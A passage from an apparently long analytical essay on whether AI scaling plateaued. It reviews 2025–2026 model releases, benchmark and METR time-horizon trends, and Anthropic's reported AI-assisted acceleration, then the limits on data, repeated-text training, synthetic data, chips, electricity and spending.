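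GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford reported that the testers he trusted found the model an incremental improvement, and that the mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real difference in mathematics. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes the model as more of a product release than a new base model, because it consisted of several models and a router that chose one for each prompt.

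GPT-5 was probably the first GPT trained with less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses illustrative costs to explain why. New ways of training reasoning models improved performance so much after pretraining that a developer could cut pretraining to about a tenth and still get the same performance.

| Methods | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
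|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The factor of ten is rough and depends on the benchmark. In principle, OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the spare compute for experiments to do so, and was under competitive pressure to release something.

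We can't conclude from GPT-5's cool reception that a larger pretraining run would have failed, because OpenAI didn't attempt one. Critics can still point out that when OpenAI had to choose, reinforcement learning offered more for the money than a bigger model, as we would expect from Sara Hooker's economic argument.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last, so a threefold increase is only about a quarter of a generation on a logarithmic scale. The leading models up to late 2025 therefore provide little evidence on whether much larger pretraining is worthwhile.

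The companies that did scale up had mixed results. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model without making it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that Meta's huge Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat its rivals either. Some observers suspect that xAI's methods lagged behind its competitors'. If so, Grok 4's results reflect those methods more than the returns to scaling.

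### Larger models in 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and then, in September, GPT-6 Astra. None of the three companies has published a parameter count or training compute figure for these models, so most claims about their scale are guesswork.

| Model | What the developer says | What outsiders guess |
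|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Better pretraining and post-training | The same size as Gemini 2.5, or significantly bigger |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Research advances, with details withheld | About 10²⁷ operations |
| GPT-5.5 | No figures | Larger or better pretraining |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" | No estimate used here |

The estimate of 10²⁷ operations for Mythos is speculation by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes him as expecting that larger or better pretraining accounted for much of the improvement in Mythos and in an OpenAI model code-named Spud, apparently GPT-5.5. If his estimate is right, Mythos used roughly as many operations as GPT-5 would have needed to stay on OpenAI's old trend. Epoch AI's You had not expected a pretraining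 run of that size before 2027. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Mythos as for its Opus models, which may mean Mythos is larger but doesn't confirm the estimate.

OpenAI's phrase about "big bets" comes from its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI had forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It may well have, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's size as undisclosed.

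### The measured trends

Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so the ECI can keep rising as harder benchmarks replace saturated ones. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and, for Astra, its September 2026 page on that model. The last column is simple arithmetic.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
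|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 142 | about 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | about 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

The differences between the later rates are unreliable, since Gemini 3 Pro's true score could be anywhere from 151.5 to 158.4. But the table shows no plateau. Epoch AI found that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, the same month Gary Marcus argued that language models were running into diminishing returns.

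METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later found that a modelling choice had inflated the recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the overall increase. For Mythos Preview, METR could report only "at least 16 hours" because its test set can't reliably measure performance on longer tasks. Plotting that lower bound as an ordinary data point would make progress appear to slow because of the limits of the test.

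Some tests went from nearly impossible to nearly solved. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems between those two results, so they are not strictly comparable. On the same corrected set, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 95.0% and Sol 92.5%, which leaves little room to show improvement.

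ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9% for Astra.

### How the testing affects the score

The two Astra results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a task to a model, carries out the actions the model chooses and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. ARC Prize got 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long record. The switch added 37 points with no further training, more than the 32 points between Opus 5 and Astra on the standard harness. The higher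 figure may be closer to what customers get, as OpenAI argues, but only the lower one allows a fair comparison with other models.

Inference compute has a similar effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives the same trained model, Astra, 43 points on its Intelligence Index at the lowest reasoning setting and 57 at the highest.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of tests. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra at 61.2 on one edition of the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9, a difference of 0.3 points. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had gained six points on Sol, using a new edition of the index. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains how this can happen. Benchmark designers decide which tasks to include and how to weight them, and these decisions stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. A plateau or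 a jump on one index is therefore weak evidence until other measures agree. METR's horizons have the advantage of being measured in time, a unit that exists outside the test.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning?

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve on four measures of capability to find out when and how growth sped up. On three of them, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on the fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, did not speed up.

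These fits of scores against dates can't show which part of the reasoning recipe caused the change, because its three parts arrived together. Within a few months, developers began to do more reinforcement learning after pretraining, use more compute on each answer and have their models write out their reasoning.

OpenAI's published losses help separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training and reasoning. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 24 points while the loss of its base models hardly changed, which supports Zvi Mowshowitz's conclusion that most of the progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the ECI score rose by another 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra, at a faster annual rate than before. Better pretraining probably contributed to this second rise, but how much is unknown, because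 OpenAI also increased its use of reinforcement learning and the losses cover only OpenAI's own code.

Longer reasoning is not a good explanation for Astra's gain over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Artificial Analysis found that Astra used fewer tokens per task. Each task still cost about 60% more because OpenAI charges more per token for Astra. The higher price may reflect a larger model or what customers are willing to pay.

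### The Mythos jump

The most detailed public analysis of a single release covers Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. AECI scores had risen along a nearly straight line until Mythos, which scored well above that line. Forecasting AI Futures reports two Anthropic estimates of how much progress had sped up.

| Assumed start of the faster trend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
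|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The second estimate depends on the rise between two models announced two months apart, so it is very weak evidence of a lasting rate. Benjamin Todd made the same point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and suggested that Mythos might be the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

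Anthropic's next release fits Todd's suggestion. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored only about one point above the old trend line. Mythos scored 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year. If Anthropic had found a better method that worked at every size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the method came too late to be used in it. The jump looks more like an effect of size, because the more expensive model made a single large step while the cheaper line continued as before.

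Anthropic instead attributes the jump to advances by its researchers, which it says they made "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". It admits that it can do little to substantiate this publicly, because the details would reveal sensitive research. Better methods and a larger model could both have contributed to the jump.

People who doubt that AI progress is accelerating tend to favour the compute explanation, since it makes Mythos a one-off. But if size alone put Mythos five months ahead of the trend, then larger models were still considerably better in 2026, which counts against the view that pretraining has plateaued.

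### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. In a report published on 5 November, it estimates that the company's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the figures include several models Anthropic had not released. Including them affects the result, as Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of growth.

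METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from researchers' use of AI in their work. This is easy to misread as a finding that compute no longer matters. A simple model of the index makes the difference clearer:

points per year = s × (c + e)

Here c is the number of tenfold increases in training compute per year, e is the equivalent contribution from better methods, and s is the number of points each tenfold increase adds to the index. Suppose s is 15 and c and e are both 0.5, so that compute triples every year and better methods have the same effect as another tripling. The index then rises by 15 points a year. If it starts rising 1.9 times as fast while s and c stay the same, e must have grown to 1.4. Better methods would then be equivalent to a 25-fold increase in compute each year,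 but the growth in compute itself would still add 7.5 points a year.

The model also shows how a falling return could remain hidden. If s dropped from 15 to 12, e would only have to be slightly higher, at about 1.9, to keep the gain at 28.5 points a year. Nobody can estimate s from scores and dates alone. METR could have estimated it from the Anthropic compute data it saw, but the public version of its report doesn't include an estimate.

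A 25-fold annual improvement in methods seems very high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the speed-up may be smaller than it looks, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive.

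METR, an outside group, examined internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning that the public can't see. It reported neither a plateau nor strong diminishing returns, and it saw no evidence of bottlenecks in methods, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It warned, however, that its view had changed several times as more information came in.

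Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

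### Two sceptical readings

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI will not soon start improving itself at a runaway pace. He calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He saw no sign of acceleration in September, and he suggested that developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. METR's report, six weeks later, is evidence of acceleration, though it relies on unreleased models and Anthropic's own index.

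Naam's second point still holds. If ideas become harder to find and each gain takes more compute, the effort behind a straight line on the ECI may be rising steeply. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a similar result by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has required more research spending. These are diminishing returns of the kind that any power law allows. Naam doesn't side with those who predicted a plateau, and he expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology".

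Marcus can read the same record as support for his claim that "pure scaling" failed. The gains of 2024 and 2025 came largely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while OpenAI's base models barely improved. He has a good case for those two years, but the falling losses of 2026 weaken it, as does Mythos's advantage if it came from size. According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he also disputed that Astra amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of Astra's best results, says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

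Another cautious forecast, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, raised the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which could probably continue for not much more than a year. If so, progress would slow in 2026. Epoch AI had set about the same limit in September 2025. A year later, growth in the ECI had not slowed, so either reinforcement learning kept scaling for longer than expected or something else kept up the pace, such as larger pretraining runs or the use of AI in research.

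### What a plateau would have looked like

A true plateau in pretraining would appear first inside a company, as a large run whose loss was higher than forecast even after engineers had ruled out faults. If this happened at several companies, they would stop building larger models even if they had the chips. Larger base models trained on the same data would also do no better than smaller ones on tests where scores could still improve.

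If reinforcement learning had plateaued, a model would gain nothing from much more training, even on new and harder problems. If AI as a whole had plateaued, everyone would see the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) flatten and new benchmarks stay unsolved for years. By contrast, scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for a few months at most.

Public evidence doesn't rule out that OpenAI privately saw the first of these signs in 2024. Here is how well the main claims from that year hold up.

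| Claim made in 2024 | The record to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models are hitting the same ceiling on capabilities (Marc Andreessen) | Refuted by every broad measure above |
| The next generation won't bring as big a jump as GPT-4 (The Obsolete Newsletter) | Supported by the reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, though neither was a full step up in compute |
| Gains from scaling up pretraining have plateaued (Ilya Sutskever, as paraphrased by Reuters) | Fits most of OpenAI's losses up to GPT-5.2, but not GPT-4.5's or the later ones |
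| "There is no wall" (Sam Altman) | Supported for AI progress as a whole, unproven for pretraining alone |
| Scaling will not lead to general intelligence (Marcus) | Untouched, since none of these tests measures it |

Sutskever's claim is the hardest to judge. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the later OpenAI models with flat losses used little more pretraining compute than GPT-4. If so, the losses stayed flat because OpenAI had stopped scaling pretraining, and they don't show what a larger run would have achieved.

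## Whether data, computing power and money can keep growing

Scaling curves predict how much models would improve with more text and compute, but developers still have to obtain both. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%. If model size and data should grow in equal proportion, the amount of training text would have to double every year to keep up with compute.

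### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of web text from the size of Google's index. The index held about 250 billion pages, averaging about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged only 10% to 40% of web text good enough for training, but developers can train on that part several times. With both adjustments, the effective stock was about 400 trillion tokens.

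At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 5% of the effective stock and not far above the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3. A model with 20 trillion parameters would need the whole stock and about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Villalobos and colleagues expected training runs to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. This would happen about a year earlier if developers used five times as many tokens per parameter to get smaller models that are cheaper to run. If Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ operations for Claude Mythos Preview is right, fourfold annual growth in training compute would reach the limit in early 2029.

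In an earlier version of this forecast, cited in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revised estimate includes filtered web pages, which had turned out to train models at least as well as curated collections, and allows for training on the same text more than once.

The same researchers also sized up other sources.

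| Source | Size in tokens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Social media platforms | About 1,000 trillion | Privacy, low quality, divided among rival companies |
| Messaging apps | About 1,000 trillion | Privacy |
| Video | Equivalent to 1,350 trillion | Uncertain value for learning language |
| Images | Equivalent to 300 trillion | Uncertain value for learning language |
| Ten million people paid to write full time | About 90 trillion a year | Hundreds of billions of dollars in wages |

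They concluded that private text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and that there are too few images and videos to prevent it. On these figures, video would only postpone the limit, even though the Gemini team may well have had plenty of it left, as it said in 2025.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times over. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

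D' = U · [1 + 15 · (1 - e^(-R/15))]

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 16.0 |

They also found that mixing Python code into the training text can double the effective amount of data, even for tasks in ordinary language.

The formula overestimates the value of repeated text because it leaves out the harm repetition can do. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty that grows faster than the number of repetitions and is larger for big models with little text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, likewise found that the best number of passes through a fixed body of text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters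 to four for one with two billion.

Chai and Xiong also measured when repeated tokens become worth only half as much, on average, as fresh ones. This happens after about

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D counts all training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. A one-trillion-parameter model with 20 trillion unique tokens would reach this point after nine or ten passes. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model behind the formula had 361 million parameters.

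If the text and the training recipe are both fixed, the fitted scaling curve predicts a point past which more compute raises the loss, however the developer divides it between a larger model and more passes over the text. For 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes.

### More compute on the same text

The limit on repeating training data comes from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that also apply to new text. Developers can reduce overfitting with weight decay, which keeps pulling the model's parameters towards zero. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, ten times the usual weight decay cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%.

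Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. They reached a lower loss with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
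| Standard | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 |
| Ensembles of ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row, a figure that assumes infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so even a fivefold reduction in the text needed would offset less than two years of growth. The fitted loss with unlimited text is also about 1.9, so most of the reducible loss would remain with 200 million tokens, no matter how much compute a developer used.

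Still, the point at which more compute stops helping depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) followed Lovelace's recipe on 100 million tokens. The loss fell to 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations, then rose with more compute. When they tuned weight decay and learning rate for each model and added ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and below 3.20 at ten times as many.

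Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on text with randomly hidden tokens as well as on the original text. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for size and data, so it misses this and probably understates the effect on the biggest models.

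Training time can also limit scaling. A batch is the text a model processes between two updates of its parameters. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches than usual reduce overfitting, apparently because their updates are noisier. On one billion tokens, they lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss from 3.124 to 2.977. But smaller batches require many more updates, which have to happen one after another. Min extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens and estimated that training would take 214 passes over the data, 340 million updates and 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. The run would use about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, close to Greenblatt's guess for Mythos, so a leading company might be able to pay for the computing power, but the run would take too long to be practical. Min calls the numbers illustrative, since they go far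 beyond anything tested.

### Are steps or text the limit?

In Liu and Gore's theory, the limit is the number of training updates, so they argue that developers worry too much about unique text. When a model sees each text once, updates and text grow together, so a curve of loss against data can't show which of them lowers the loss. Liu and Gore suggest that once a dataset is large and varied enough, more updates on the same text may reduce the loss further.

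A fair test trains two identical models for the same number of updates, one on fresh text and one on repeated text. If the number of updates is the limit, both should reach the same loss. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens, roughly as this predicts, but heavily repeated text clearly did worse than fresh text. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, the repeated run did worse than a single pass over the same text. Min found that the smallest batches, which allow the most updates, lowered the loss on the training text but raised it on new text.

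Liu and Gore could reply that a billion tokens aren't varied enough. Chai and Xiong's results partly support this, since the damage from a given number of repetitions shrinks as unique text per parameter grows. But developers normally enlarge the model along with the text, which leaves that ratio unchanged. To settle the matter, Liu and Gore would have to specify how much text is enough, and someone would then have to run the comparison with billions of parameters and trillions of tokens.

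### Synthetic text and reused models

Models can write more text than people can. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether such text is useful for training. Models trained repeatedly on model output produce increasingly uniform, unrealistic text, though adding human text reduces the problem. Training on model output works better in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can discard wrong answers.

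Kim and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one small model on it together with the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size without synthetic text and 3.32 for the full ensemble. Training on text from a single model no larger than the one being trained also helped. The method used no new human text, so synthetic data can get more out of existing text by using more compute, though it can't supply facts that the original text lacks.

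Developers can also save compute by training an existing model further instead of starting again. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested this in more than 450 runs with small models. They either continued training on code or mathematics, or enlarged the model, for instance by copying its layers, and trained it again. The reducible loss followed

A · D₁^(-a) · D₂^(-(b - c·log D₁))

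where D₁ and D₂ are the tokens in the first and second stages. A longer first stage gives a better starting point but lowers the exponent of the second. In an invented example, the exponent is 0.20 after a first stage of 10 billion tokens and drops by 0.03 with every tenfold increase. Ten times as much second-stage text then removes 37% of the reducible loss after 10 billion tokens, but only 28% after a trillion.

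A company that keeps extending an old model could blame the architecture for fading returns, even though a model trained from scratch would do better. The experiments involved new subjects or larger models, and they don't show that ordinary pretraining saturates in this way.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. It found that electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip production. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from 10²⁷ operations in 2026, they would reach that size in early 2030.

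A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, enough to use up the stock of text, would need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. By a rough calculation, finishing the run in that time would take about 14 million H100s, roughly 70 times as many chips as xAI used for Grok 4. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they would need less power, but supplying it would still be a problem. Villalobos and colleagues note that American grids were already struggling to supply data centres and that new transmission lines often take many years.

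A company can spread a training run over several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. But extra chips shorten a run only if they process larger batches or split the work of each update. Beyond some size, larger batches improve the model less per token, and splitting each update across more chips adds communication delays.

### How many tenfold steps money can buy

Dario Amodei guessed in late 2024 that a leading model cost about $1 billion. In January 2026 the investor Dubach counted another $500 billion in commitments to AI hardware by the largest cloud companies. If four companies each spent a quarter of that, $125 billion, every year, a three-month training run on all of one company's chips would use a quarter of its annual spending. That is about $31 billion, or 31 times Amodei's estimate.

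| Cost of one three-month run | Tenfold steps above $1 billion | Hardware spending needed per company and year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 | $40 billion |
| $100 billion | 2 | $400 billion |
| $1 trillion | 3 | $4 trillion |

The second tenfold step would require about three times the assumed spending, and the third would require a single company to spend more than 3% of the world's economic output. Raising the assumed spending by half would add less than a fifth of a step. The estimate is also optimistic, because companies need many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Cheaper chips would provide more computing power for the same money, but spending alone can probably fund only one or two more tenfold steps, and only if revenue grows quickly enough to pay for them.

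### What slower growth would look like

If compute grew more slowly, progress would slow even if the scaling law still held. With Liu and Gore's exponent of one sixth, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute. The table shows how long that takes if compute grows fivefold or twofold a year. The last column also includes a 2.5-fold annual improvement in methods, the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

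| Annual growth in compute | Tenfold steps in compute per year | Years to halve the reducible loss | With better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.70 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 6.0 | 2.6 |

The slowdown cuts the pace by 57% without better methods and by 36% with them. Scaling would seem to have begun to fail on a chart of loss against dates, even though the points would still lie on the old curve when plotted against compute.

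But methods may not keep improving at the same rate. The estimate of 2.5 could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, and at the low end, halving the loss would take four and a half years with compute doubling each year. Progress in methods also depends on compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, so part of the measured improvement in methods came from training larger models. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, and they would have less of it to spare.
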